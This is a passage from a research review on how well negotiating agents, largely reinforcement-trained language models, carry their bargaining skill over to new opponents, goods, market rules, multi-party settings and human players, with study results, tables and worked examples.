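Training raised the model's reward by 0.75 against the training seller and by 0.68 against GPT-5.4. These figures overstate how much of the improvement in bargaining carried over, which would be about nine-tenths, because they include the benefit of learning to keep to a budget. Before training, the model offered more than its budget in 32% of its negotiations with GPT-5.4, compared with 10% with the training seller, and each such offer ended the talks with a reward of −1. Training almost eliminated these offers,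 which is a real improvement, but keeping to a budget is the same task whoever the seller is. Without the penalties, the benefit of training would be roughly 0.65 against the training seller and 0.36 against GPT-5.4.

Even this comparison does not show how much the buyer lost by practising with a different seller, because a tougher seller leaves less to win and so a smaller benefit is to be expected. Measuring that loss would require a buyer trained directly against GPT-5.4. If that buyer earned 0.45, the original buyer's training would have carried over almost perfectly, but if it earned 0.7, the original buyer would still have much to learn about this opponent.

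The deal rates suggest why both buyers did worse against the tougher seller. GPT-5.4 closed almost as many deals as it had with the easier seller, but at worse prices. The trained buyer's deal rate fell from 92% to 75%. We would expect this drop if the trained buyer kept its demanding style with a seller less willing to tolerate it, though a comparison of its opening offers would be better evidence. The style still worked for the buyer, which earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 did in the same role, but the pair missed a quarter of the deals that could have benefited both.

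Prices also got worse for the trained buyer, although its published surplus share needs correcting. Liu and colleagues report a share of 0.408 for its completed deals with GPT-5.4, the same as its average reward over all negotiations. The two figures can't both be right if a quarter of the feasible deals failed and earned nothing. Dividing the reward by the deal rate gives a share of about 0.54 per deal, compared with 0.84 against the training seller. Its reported surplus shares against the three sellers with altered instructions don't fit its rewards and deal rates either, so the table above leaves them out.

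The results with those three sellers show that a less familiar opponent is not always a more difficult one. The unyielding seller was the training seller with a new instruction, yet the trained buyer scored only 0.117 against it, far less than against the wholly unfamiliar GPT-5.4. The buyer still closed 40% of the feasible deals with the unyielding seller, while GPT-5.4 closed only 7% when it played the buyer. Some of that advantage may come from familiarity. The trained buyer had negotiated with the underlying model about 30,000 times and may have learned habits that the instruction to be stubborn did not change.

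Liu and colleagues conclude that their buyer learned transferable strategies and did not merely exploit quirks of its training seller. The result with GPT-5.4 supports this, because GPT-5.4 comes from a different developer than the training seller and is much more capable. But the two sellers may share a weakness. For example, language models in general may concede too much to a confident low offer, and the buyer may have learned to exploit that.

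### Imitation carried over, and further training removed it

Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to play both buyer and seller. The models first imitated transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then went through reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Before training and after each stage, the researchers tested the models against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that played no part in the training. Both opponents were new to the models after the imitation stage, since neither appears in the transcripts, but only o3-mini was still new after reinforcement learning.

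Imitation raised the surplus share on completed deals for both models, in both roles and against both opponents. Against o3-mini, the smaller model's share rose from 11% to 36% as a buyer and from 25% to 65% as a seller. The improvement was especially large for buyers with small budgets, who have little room to bargain. In the fifth of negotiations with the lowest budgets, the smaller model's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. After imitation, its share also varied much less between low and high budgets. Bergemann and colleagues infer that it had learned to scale its offers and concessions to the item's value rather than simply memorising prices.

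Imitation also made most of the models choosier. The larger model as a seller had closed 94.5% of feasible deals with o3-mini, and after imitation it closed only 41%. Multiplying the surplus share by the deal rate shows whether this paid. The result is approximately the percentage of all available surplus that the model captured, counting failed negotiations as zero:

| Model and role | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
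|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, buyer | GPT-4.1 | 16 | 35 | 14 |
| Smaller, buyer | o3-mini | 7 | 29 | 8 |
| Smaller, seller | GPT-4.1 | 26 | 43 | 25 |
| Smaller, seller | o3-mini | 17 | 37 | 18 |
| Larger, buyer | GPT-4.1 | 23 | 32 | 21 |
| Larger, buyer | o3-mini | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Larger, seller | GPT-4.1 | 38 | 29 | 40 |
| Larger, seller | o3-mini | 31 | 25 | 36 |

Imitating DeepSeek-R1's transcripts helped the smaller model in both roles and the larger one as a buyer. As a seller, the larger model held out for better prices and lost so many deals that it ended up with less. Each effect had the same direction against both opponents, so the effects of imitation did not depend much on which of the two the models faced.

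A second imitation study supports the same conclusion. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) trained a buyer, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model, on dialogues people had preferred. All the dialogues came from one kind of negotiation, with deceptive sellers from the GPT and Gemini families. Against a DeepSeek seller, across nine kinds of negotiation, the buyer consistently did better than a baseline prompted to reason before acting. Most of these tests changed both the seller and the kind of negotiation, so they don't show how well the buyer performed under each change alone.

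In Bergemann and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning then undid most of the effects of imitation. Surplus shares and deal rates returned to roughly their original levels, which was a loss for every model and role except the larger seller. The models also lost the skill against GPT-4.1, the opponent they were training with, so the decline was not a failure to carry the skill over to new opponents.

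### How the reward went wrong

Bergemann and colleagues blame their reward, which added up four parts. The agent could get up to 0.5 each for writing messages in the right format, issuing commands that ran without errors, and being consistent, such as not accepting a worse offer than one it had already refused. The fourth part, worth up to 1, was the agent's share of the surplus, or 0 if it made no deal or made one at a loss.

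Suppose a lamp costs its maker 40 to make and a customer will pay no more than 30. Selling at 30 loses the maker 10, while refusing loses nothing. This reward gives both choices 0 for surplus, and both can get full marks for everything else if the maker's offers were consistent. When a gain is possible, accepting usually earns some reward for surplus and walking away never does. Training therefore strengthens the tendency to accept profitable deals without weakening the tendency to accept deals that lose money. Liu and colleagues' reward avoided this flaw by giving a buyer a negative reward for paying more than its budget.

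The smaller model's record as a seller fits this explanation. Bergemann and colleagues gave it 400 negotiations with o3-mini in which no price could benefit both sides. It sold at a loss in 16 of them (4.0%) before training, once after imitation, and 26 times (6.5%) after reinforcement learning. Against GPT-4.1 the counts were 16, 2 and 16. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that meeting an unseen opponent made the model's eagerness to close deals worse. But the difference between 16 and 26 could be chance, whether one compares the two opponents after reinforcement learning or the model's results against o3-mini before and after all training. The rise from 1 to 26 is too large to be chance. The larger model almost never sold at a loss at any stage, so the same faulty reward visibly harmed only the smaller one.

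The reward is a less convincing explanation for the fall in surplus. If reinforcement learning had simply optimised the surplus part of the reward, the models should have captured more from GPT-4.1 after that stage than before it. In three of the four cases they captured much less, even though training penalised drifting too far from what they had learned by imitation. The smaller seller, for example, fell from 43% of the available surplus to 25%. The other three parts of the reward, which make up 60% of its maximum, may have outweighed the surplus. A model could then have received a higher reward by sending cleaner and more consistent messages while bargaining worse.

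Liu and colleagues also used a reward that gave 0 for walking away from a profitable deal, but their buyer learned to hold out for very low prices. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a negotiator greedy as well as accommodating. The two studies differ in the opponent, the size of the model, the starting point and the rest of the reward, so we can't tell from comparing them which of these mattered.

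### People as new opponents

The sellers and buyers in these tests were all language models. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people bargain differently. In the study, four players fought over 12 territories in a simplified version of the board game Risk, each with a secret objective to capture two particular regions. Players could negotiate in private, promise not to attack and send each other troops, but no rule made them keep their promises. Forty students and staff from one university played 82 games in total, with three AI opponents in each game. The researchers then replayed the same 82 starting positions with an AI in the person's seat, using six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

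People won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22.0% for the mix of AI players. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, won 44.6% from the same positions. More relevantly, people reached a deal in 73.5% of their negotiations, according to O'Neill and colleagues' tables (their text has 83.5%), compared with 94.0% for the AI players. People negotiated only with AIs, so the AI opponents failed to reach a deal much more often when the other party was a person.

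People also made about one-sixth as many promises to send troops per deal as the AI players did (0.06 against 0.38). They accepted a proposal without a counteroffer in 56.3% of their deals, compared with 67.6% for the AI players and 79.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the gap between people and the AI players falls just short of statistical significance. People kept 65.4% of their agreements, which is clearly below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.7% but not reliably different from the mixed AI players' 70.2%.

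O'Neill and colleagues then tried to make the AI players more like people. Telling them to make more ambitious demands raised their win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%. They still reached a deal in 95.1% of their negotiations, so they lost almost no agreements by asking for more. Telling them to use deception when necessary raised the win rate to 32.7%. All the players in these games were AIs. An agent trained against them would quickly learn to rely on opponents accepting ambitious demands. People walk away more often, so this strategy could work less well against them.

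This is only a prediction, because the AI players in the conquest game followed prompts and had no training in the game. O'Neill and colleagues warn that self-play may not teach an agent to deal with opponents whose goals, weaknesses and reasoning differ from its own.

Two cases involve trained negotiators and people, but neither shows how a negotiator that has practised only against language models would fare with people. In 2022 Etan Green and Barry Plunkett trained neural networks to bargain on eBay. According to Bergemann and colleagues, the networks outperformed people by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer, much as the strongest language models do against one another. But the networks learned from records of past eBay transactions, so human bargaining was not new to them. In the same year, Meta's Cicero became the first AI to reach human-level performance in Diplomacy,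 a game in which seven players negotiate plans and alliances. O'Neill and colleagues cite later work suggesting that planning ability matters more than negotiation in that game, so Cicero's success is weak evidence about bargaining skill.

### Why the choice of opponents changes the result

Whether a negotiator scores well against unseen opponents depends partly on which opponents the researchers picked. In a tournament among five untrained models, Bergemann and colleagues had each seller negotiate 200 times with each of the five buyers in cases where no price could benefit both sides. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 23 of its 200 negotiations with o3 (11.5%), but in none of its 800 with the other four buyers, one of which was its own copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss 19 times against o3 and never against the other buyers.

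Opponents can also change which of two negotiators looks better. Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, studied this using results from a 2022 competition for negotiating programs. Teams submitted 19 agents, most with strategies that people had designed and tuned by hand. Every agent met every other agent 50 times, each time with newly generated issues and preferences. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1, and both agents got 0 if they did not agree within 60 seconds. Renting reran the competition many times to reduce the role of luck.

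The ranking depended on the measure used and on how much the two sides' interests conflicted. An agent called ChargingBoul had the highest average payoff for itself, 0.739, although it failed to reach agreement in 11% of its negotiations. Agent007 ranked first by the sum of both sides' payoffs and reached agreement 99% of the time, but ranked only eighth by its own payoff. DreamTeam109Agent ranked first when the two sides' interests were strongly opposed and seventh when they largely coincided.

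To find out how much an agent's rank depended on which other agents were competing, Renting ranked the agents in every possible group of two or more of the 19, 524,268 groups in all. Every agent came first in some groups. SmartAgent, which finished last in the full competition, came first in 583 groups. ChargingBoul, the overall winner, came first in only about a third of them all.

The most instructive agent is MiCRO, which finished tenth. It ranks all possible agreements from best to worst for itself and starts by proposing the best. Each time the opponent makes a new proposal, MiCRO moves one step down its list, and if the opponent repeats an old proposal, MiCRO repeats one too. It accepts any offer that is at least as good for itself as its next proposal. It doesn't try to work out what the opponent wants. Two copies of MiCRO earn 0.820 each against each other, and no other agent in the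 competition earns that much against MiCRO, so if everyone used it, nobody could gain by switching to another of the 19 agents.

MiCRO's low rank comes from opponents with which it rarely reaches a good agreement. Against one called ProcrastinAgent, it earns only 0.104, while ChargingBoul earns 0.490. Against MiCRO, ChargingBoul earns 0.764, less than the 0.820 MiCRO earns against a copy of itself. If an agent will meet only MiCRO and ProcrastinAgent, and a fraction *q* of its opponents are ProcrastinAgents, MiCRO's average payoff is 0.820 − 0.716*q* and ChargingBoul's is 0.764 − 0.274*q*. MiCRO is then the better choice only if *q* is below about 13%, so a developer who doesn't know *q* can't say which agent is the better negotiator.

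Averages also hide the possibility that the agents have no consistent order. In head-to-head payoffs, SuperAgent outscores Tjaronchery10Agent by 0.534 to 0.501, Tjaronchery10Agent outscores LearningAgent by 0.504 to 0.452, and LearningAgent outscores SuperAgent by 0.630 to 0.598. These gaps are small but unlikely to come from statistical noise alone in Renting's results. Rating systems such as Elo, which is used in chess, rank competitors by a single number each, so they cannot represent this cycle. Renting concludes that no single measure is robust enough to rank negotiating agents, and it would be safer to publish results for each opponent separately.

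Liu and colleagues' study holds up fairly well under this kind of scrutiny. Their trained buyer earned a higher reward than GPT-5.4 against each of the five sellers, so no mixture of those sellers would reverse the order. An untested kind of seller or a different measure still could. Neither buyer was consistently better at closing mutually beneficial deals. GPT-5.4 closed more deals than the trained buyer with a copy of itself and with the begging seller, about as many with the seller used in training, and fewer with the other two.

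## New situations: different goods, rules and numbers of parties

Many early learned negotiators could not negotiate at all in a new situation, because a standard neural network takes a fixed number of inputs and returns a fixed number of outputs. Suppose a policy learns to negotiate lamp orders with five possible prices, four delivery dates and three colours. Its network might have one input and one output for each of these 12 options. If the next order includes a choice of guarantee, the network has no inputs or outputs for the guarantee options.

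*Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Renting, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways earlier researchers dealt with the fact that issues and options vary between negotiations. Some trained the agent on a fixed set of issues and options, so the learned policy could not be used in negotiations with different ones. Others reduced each offer to a few figures that exist in every negotiation, such as how much the offer was worth to the agent. The learned policy then chose only how much to ask for, and a separate procedure searched for an offer worth that amount. This works for any list of issues, but it discards information, because two offers worth the same to the agent can be worth very different amounts to its opponent.

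A language model can attempt any sale, because a description of the sale fits into a prompt. How well a trained model bargains in a new situation depends partly on how much that situation shares with the task it practised. The smallest change is a new item under the same rules, such as a sofa instead of a lamp. Next come new preferences and issues, as when the parties must also settle delivery and repairs. Negotiations with more parties are further away, since a seller has to choose whom to bargain with and may have rivals. The largest change is to a different kind of interaction, such as a strike or an alliance, which may not involve a sale. This order is based on resemblance to the practised task, which is only a rough guide to difficulty, because even a small change can make an agent bargain much worse if it removes something the agent relied on.

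### New items under the same rules

Learned bargaining behaviour seems to transfer well to new items when everything else stays the same. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* describes a seller that trained on Amazon products. Its average reward was about 0.55 on those products by the end of training, and 0.580 on 128 products it had never seen. This is unsurprising, because the simulation set the buyers' budgets as percentages of each product's list price. A new product changed the description and the scale of the prices, but offers at the same percentages of the list price still made sense.

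The used-car sale that Tabacof and Joglekar withheld from training is a slightly larger change of situation. They trained models of four sizes in two ways each, and compared each of the eight with the same model before training. Only two showed a clear gain on cars. One, with 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), gained 0.032, compared with 0.063 across all nine domains. The other, with 2.3 billion, gained 0.059, more than its overall gain of about 0.037.

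The other six models may have learned something they could use in a car sale, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell. Each model had only 128 car negotiations, compared with 1,152 in the whole evaluation. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-billion-parameter model's gain runs from 0.003 to 0.063. One of the other models gained 0.023 overall, and with about as much uncertainty, that gain could carry over to car sales in full and still be undetectable. Tabacof and Joglekar had planned to double the number of car negotiations in this case, but did not because of the cost.

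### New preferences and issues

When a negotiation covers more than one issue, a good negotiator has to look for trades between them. Suppose the lamp-maker and the customer must settle both the price (high or low) and the delivery date (this week or next month). The customer gives fast delivery a weight of 0.7 and a low price 0.3. The maker gives a high price 0.8 and slow delivery 0.2. Fast delivery at a high price is worth 0.7 to the customer and 0.8 to the maker, while slow delivery at a low price is worth 0.3 and 0.2. Each party gets what it wants on one issue in either case, but the first agreement is far better for both. An agent that has only haggled over prices has never had to look for such a trade. Bergemann and colleagues, whose models bargained over a single price, left this kind of negotiation to future work.

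Renting and colleagues wanted one policy that could handle any list of issues and options, so they represented each negotiation as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each option has a point joined to the point for its issue, and each issue's point is joined to a central one. An option's point holds five numbers: how much the agent values the option, whether it was in the agent's last offer, whether it was in the opponent's last offer, and how often each side has proposed it. An issue's point holds the issue's weight and its number of options. The central point holds the number of issues and the time used so far.

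A graph neural network updates the numbers at each point by combining them with the numbers at neighbouring points. Within each round, it uses the same learned formula at every point, so a larger graph requires no additional learning. Renting and colleagues used four rounds, which is just enough for information about one issue to affect a choice about another. For example, information about a delivery date passes to the delivery issue, then the centre, then the price issue and finally each possible price. A second formula, also shared by all options, then turns each option's numbers into a score, and the policy uses these scores to choose one option for each issue. It uses the numbers at the centre to decide whether to accept the opponent's offer.

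Each training negotiation had a newly generated set of issues, options and preferences, with between 200 and 1,000 possible agreements and a deadline of 40 rounds. The opponents were four simple programs. One conceded early, one late and one steadily, and the fourth made random offers and accepted any offer worth more than 0.6 to it on a scale from 0 to 1. Renting and colleagues repeated the training ten times from different random starting points.

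In a first test on a single fixed problem, the method did about as well as an earlier network that could handle only one problem. It then performed well against four simple programs on randomly generated problems it had never seen. But when the researchers added opponents from the 2022 negotiation competition, including ChargingBoul and MiCRO, and retrained the policy, it did much worse, even against the four simple programs.

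The problems were new in both tests, so their novelty can't explain this fall. Renting and colleagues suspect that the policy could not tell its opponents apart. Its input included the latest offers and how often each option had come up, but not the order of earlier offers, so it had little information about how an opponent was conceding. Many competition programs also make no concessions until shortly before the deadline. To learn to deal with them, a policy must make many moves that achieve nothing before it reaches one that matters, and random exploration rarely gets that far.

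The success on unseen problems is also limited, because the test problems came from the same random generator as the training problems. The particular issues were new but fell within the same range. In the thesis that republished the work, Renting accordingly claims success only on unseen "linear-additive" scenarios, in which the value of an agreement is the sum of the values of its parts. Many real preferences do not add up this way. In meeting scheduling, which Renting proposes as a practical challenge for negotiating agents, the best time may depend on the place. Nine o'clock may suit someone if they can join online but not if they have to cross a city.

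Renting's thesis also concludes that performance carried over to unseen opponents, but the graph-network experiments do not support this, because the policy was trained and tested against the same sets of opponents. They do show that training on varied problems prepared the policy for new problems of the same type, much as practice on many grid layouts prepared Zhang and colleagues' agents for new layouts.

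### More parties

A negotiator with one possible partner can hold out for a good price as long as the partner doesn't walk away. If the negotiator has rivals, the partner may make a deal with one of them instead. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compares nine kinds of negotiating program in a simulated freight market where this competition matters a great deal. Each shipper negotiates with every carrier at once. A matching procedure then pairs them, with shippers preferring the lowest price they have agreed and carriers preferring the highest. A carrier can therefore agree a price with several shippers and still get no work.

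One of the programs was trained by reinforcement learning in one-to-one negotiations, without rivals. As a carrier, it outperformed all eight competitors when carriers were scarce. But when there were only seven shippers for nine carriers, it found a match in 16% of negotiations, down from 62%. The shortage of shippers alone cannot explain this drop, since seven shippers are enough for the average carrier to find a match up to 78% of the time. The program probably demanded prices that were good in a one-to-one negotiation but unattractive to any shipper with a cheaper carrier available.

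A second version, trained against rivals, found a match more than 91% of the time in every condition. Yet as a shipper it earned less than all eight competitors in two of the three conditions. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues traced this to some of its inputs having different values in the tournament than in training. This software fault would do as much harm to a system in use as a failure of bargaining. A negotiator can also fail under the market's rules for reasons unrelated to bargaining. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 found a match only 2.5% of the time because its replies took longer than the 90-second limit on the researchers' computer.

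### A seller moves from three buyers to five

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* tests the opposite situation, in which the trained agent has no rivals and several possible partners. The agent is a seller with one product and three possible buyers, who cannot see one another's conversations. The seller can send seven messages, with at most three to any one buyer, so it cannot bargain fully with all of them. Its reward for a deal is its profit divided by the difference between the list price and its cost, capped at 1. It gets 0 for no deal and −1 for breaking the rules, for example by offering to sell below cost. The buyers in training were copies of the buyer that Liu and colleagues had trained.

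One buyer can pay 40–55% of the list price, another 65–80%, and the third 100–115%. The seller doesn't know which is which, and the opening offers don't show it, because software sets them all at 25–30% of the list price. The seller must therefore bargain to find the buyer with the highest budget.

The last skill the seller, a version of Qwen3, learned was recognising the richest buyer. In the first 12 steps of training it learned not to sell below cost, an error it had made in about a quarter of negotiations. Up to about step 30 it closed more deals, but its prices were near cost and it showed no sign of recognising the richest buyer. After that, prices rose steadily, and by step 60 about 97% of its deals were with the richest buyer.

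One example is a bag for a pushchair, with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. The untrained model wrote to only one of the three buyers and sold the bag for $19. The trained seller asked all three for the list price. Two barely raised their offers. The third raised its offer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. The seller's profit was 85% of the most it could have made.

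The researchers then changed the budgets, the opening offers, the mix of buyers and the size of the market, as described earlier. They drew every budget evenly from the whole range between 40% and 115% of the list price, and the seller now had nine messages for five buyers. The table compares the two markets, with 256 negotiations per seller in each. The deal rates cover all negotiations. A profitable deal was always possible in the original market, but in the new one all five buyers could occasionally be too poor for one.

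| Seller | Average reward, original → new | Deal rate, original → new | Deals made with the richest buyer, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained seller | 0.580 → 0.540 | 82.8% → 70.7% | 99.5% → 70.7% |
| Same model before training | −0.151 → 0.059 | 35.5% → 73.7% | 57.1% → 56.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with reasoning | 0.123 → 0.400 | 68.0% → 95.1% | 38.2% → 46.5% |
| GPT-5.1 without reasoning | 0.046 → 0.241 | 65.3% → 91.8% | 42.9% → 69.1% |

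The trained seller's reward fell only slightly in the new market, which could be due to chance, while all 12 comparison models did better. The trained seller's lead over the strongest of them, GPT-5.1 with reasoning, shrank from 0.457 to 0.140.

The researchers attribute the smaller lead to the opening offers. In the original market, the richest buyer made the highest opening offer in 31.7% of negotiations, about what chance would produce with three buyers. In the new market, which had five buyers, the richest made the highest opening offer in 63.7% of negotiations, compared with 20% by chance. A seller could therefore do fairly well by going straight to the highest bidder, without the search the trained seller had learned. GPT-5.1 without reasoning seems to have done this. It wrote to an average of only 1.11 buyers, yet its share of deals with the richest buyer rose to 69.1%.

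This explanation fits GPT-5.1 with reasoning less well. It made only 46.5% of its deals with the richest buyer, although choosing the highest opening offer would have identified that buyer in 63.7% of negotiations. Its reward still more than tripled. The new budgets may have helped, because a seller that settles for the second-richest buyer loses much less under them. In the original market, the richest buyer could pay 107.5% of the list price on average and the second richest only 72.5%. In the new market, where five budgets are drawn uniformly between 40% and 115% of the list price, these averages are 102.5% and 90%.

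The same change slightly lowered the most a seller could earn. In the original market, one buyer could always pay the full list price. In the new one, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of the five buyers can. The trained seller's score held steady, but the search was easier and there was somewhat less to win, so we can't tell from the score alone how much of its skill it kept. Its advantage over the same model before training fell from 0.731 to 0.481, so about two-thirds of the benefit remained.

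The model's firmness on price carried over. When it made a deal, it captured 77% of the difference between cost and list price, up from 70%, although it made fewer deals. It did not contact more buyers when their number rose from three to five, writing to 2.39 on average compared with 2.47 before. This could be a habit from training, or a sensible response to opening offers that gave it reason to ignore some buyers. It found the richest buyer only slightly more often than GPT-5.1 without reasoning did.

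Of the four changes, the new buyers were probably the mildest. The seller had trained with one of the three snapshots, so on average a third of the buyers it met were familiar. Average opening offers ranged from 31% to 37% of the list price across the snapshots, which kept between 64% and 71% of the difference between list price and cost in completed deals. Despite these differences, a buyer from another developer, or a person, would be a more demanding test. To find out which change narrowed the lead, the researchers would have to rerun the market with one change at a time.

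### A different kind of interaction

The broadest test of unfamiliar situations so far is the Concordia Contest, held in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams each submitted an agent to play five games in ordinary language. Another program, the game master, determined the results of the players' words and actions. Before the contest, the organisers listed the abilities they expected each game to require.

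| Game | What the players do | Abilities expected |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling | Two to four merchants bargain over fruit prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| State formation | Leaders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must keep their own villagers' support | Negotiation, persuasion |
| Labour action | Workers choose between striking for higher wages and continuing to earn | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation |
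| Pub coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to meet in the same one, although some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, dealing with hidden information and social networks |
| Reality show | Contestants talk and then play short games such as Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour, calculation, following conventions |

Only the first game closely resembles the sales in the earlier experiments. In the strike game, for example, a worker who stays at work keeps earning and also benefits if the others win a raise. The strikers need to persuade such workers to join them or make staying at work less attractive. A seller that has practised only negotiating prices has never had to do either.

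The teams developed their agents on public versions of the games. The final evaluation used 14 unseen scenarios with different times, places, characters and numbers of players. The teams therefore knew the five types of game but not which versions their agents would face, and each agent had to handle all five types.

The organisers also varied how many of the players used the entrant's strategy. In "resident" tests, most players used it and a minority used another. In "visitor" tests, the entrant's strategy was in the minority. Resident tests show whether a majority that can rely on its own conventions keeps cooperating when a few players behave differently or try to exploit it. A visitor has to work out how the others already cooperate and fit in with them. For example, an agent that always pulls the fourth lever could do well among its own copies but fail completely as a visitor.

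The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. The average was fairly low in most scenarios, but it exceeded 0.5 in several and came close to 0.9 in one. Only five entries did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

Smith and colleagues estimate that expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in being better at persuasion, while the weakest entries were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues describe the agents as moderately successful at negotiation tasks but much weaker at persuading others or enforcing norms.

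It is hard to know how much of this is due to the abilities themselves. The organisers list every game except haggling as requiring persuasion, so the estimated effect of persuasion is largely a comparison between haggling and the other games. Only the pub game requires coordination, and only the reality show requires following conventions, so anything else that makes one of these games difficult could look like a weakness in the ability it requires. The safest conclusion is that success at haggling did not guarantee success in the other games.

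The final round also showed how much the result depended on the other players. The top five entries and the baseline agent played one another. The entry ranked first by Elo rating in the main evaluation finished last, below the baseline, and the entry ranked fourth won. Other ranking methods gave the same winner but placed the former leader fourth of the six.

The contest does not show how well what a model learns from bargaining practice carries over to new situations. Every agent used the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the entrants wrote the code that determined what the agent remembered, how it prompted the model and how it used the answers. For instance, one entry scored possible losses before each move, and the winner looked for common ground while tracking its own expected profit. Any learning from the public scenarios was done mainly by the teams.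 Several participants reported much higher scores during development than in the final evaluation, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the designs may have fitted the public scenarios too closely.

Gemma 2 was also small even by 2024 standards, and it sometimes failed to produce a meaningful reply. The average of 0.426 is therefore weak evidence of what current models would score in the same games.

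The trained language models discussed so far were tested in buying and selling, so we cannot tell from their results how a seller trained on prices would behave in a strike or an alliance, let alone in a high-stakes crisis between states. One way to begin would be to run the trained seller and the same model before training through the same Concordia games. If the trained version made larger demands or broke off more talks than the untrained one, we would know that a disposition learned in sales had carried over, whether or not it improved the score.

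## Adapting to a stranger during the negotiation

Some agents negotiate the same way every time. A lamp customer might always offer 50, then 60, and then leave. Another customer might work out from the maker's responses what kind of maker it is facing, and choose its next offer accordingly. This second customer has a fixed policy that produces different moves against different makers, so its way of reading opponents and responding to them has to carry over to new ones. The norm-adaptive agents described earlier, which switch between principles of fairness to suit a partner, are a simple example of this adaptive kind.

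### Updating beliefs after one refusal

Suppose the customer thinks the maker is equally likely to be flexible or stubborn. It expects a flexible maker to refuse an offer of 50 in 30% of cases and a stubborn maker to refuse it in 90%. It offers 50, and the maker refuses. The probability that the maker was flexible and would refuse was 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the probability that it was stubborn and would refuse was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The maker is therefore three times as likely to be stubborn as flexible, so the probability that it is stubborn has risen from 50% to 75%.

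The customer has one offer left. A flexible maker would accept 60, leaving the customer a gain of 40. A stubborn maker would accept no less than 85, leaving a gain of 15. If the customer ignored the refusal, it would still put the probability that the maker is flexible at 0.5 and would offer 60, for an average gain of 0.5 × 40 = 20. But the refusal lowers that probability to 0.25, which reduces the average gain from offering 60 to 0.25 × 40 = 10, so 85 is now the better offer.

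AI researchers call this opponent modelling. Early chess programs instead planned for a perfect opponent, but according to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the field, researchers recognised that real players have limitations. Planning for the worst case makes even less sense in bargaining, because the worst possible opponent refuses every offer, so no offer is better than any other.

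*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyses the general form of the lamp calculation. The agent starts with a list of types, each of which is a complete rule for how an opponent might behave. It compares each type's predictions with the opponent's actual moves, updates the types' probabilities, and plans its moves against the most likely types. Because each type gives a prediction for every possible history, the agent can plan even for situations it has never met, but how well it plans depends on which types are on the list.

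### Building a population of opponents

A designer could write the list of types by hand, as in the lamp example. Li, Lanctot and colleagues produced it through training in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (2023, final version 2025). Their main test was Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each. They take turns making proposals, up to ten in all, and both get 0 if they don't agree.

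Training starts with one simple policy for each player, such as making random moves. The researchers then simulate games between all the policies they have so far, choose a mixture of these policies to serve as the opponent, and train a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture. They add the new policy to the set and repeat these steps, so later policies learn to deal with opponents that have also learned to bargain.

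The new policy plans by search. Before each move, it simulates 300 ways the game might continue. In each simulation, a neural network estimates the opponent's private values, and the agent picks a policy that the opponent might be following, giving more weight to policies that fit the opponent's moves so far. This is the same kind of updating as in the lamp example, with trained policies in place of "flexible" and "stubborn". The agent then simulates play from there, and after all the simulations it makes the move the search favours. Against an opponent trained in self-play, agents with search reached higher scores than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent did.

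The choice of mixture matters because the next policy learns to play against it. Li and colleagues tried several rules based on Nash's bargaining solution, including one that picks the mixture with the largest product of the players' gains. They tested the rules in Colored Trails, a game in which two players each offer to trade coloured chips with a third, who can accept one offer or neither. On boards held back for testing, a Nash-based rule came closest to outcomes that no alternative could improve for everyone, and such rules took five of the top six places. This test measured how efficiently agents bargained with others trained alongside them, so it does not show that they would do well with strangers.

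In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained more than 100 agents of this kind and chose four to play Deal or No Deal with human strangers: the two most competitive, the most cooperative and the fairest. They added an agent trained in ordinary self-play. Each of 129 participants played one game with each of the five agents and earned 10 cents a point. Another 217 people played one another. The table gives average points.

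| Agent | Person's points | Agent's points | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

People playing one another averaged 6.93. Only games with the fair agent had a comparable joint result, and most of the benefit went to the person. The self-play agent, which has no separate step for identifying its opponent, earned the most for itself, though its lead over the cooperative and fair agents is within the margin of error. It also earned far more with people than with copies of itself (4.85). The two competitive agents had ranked near the top in a tournament among the agents but scored the lowest of the five with people.

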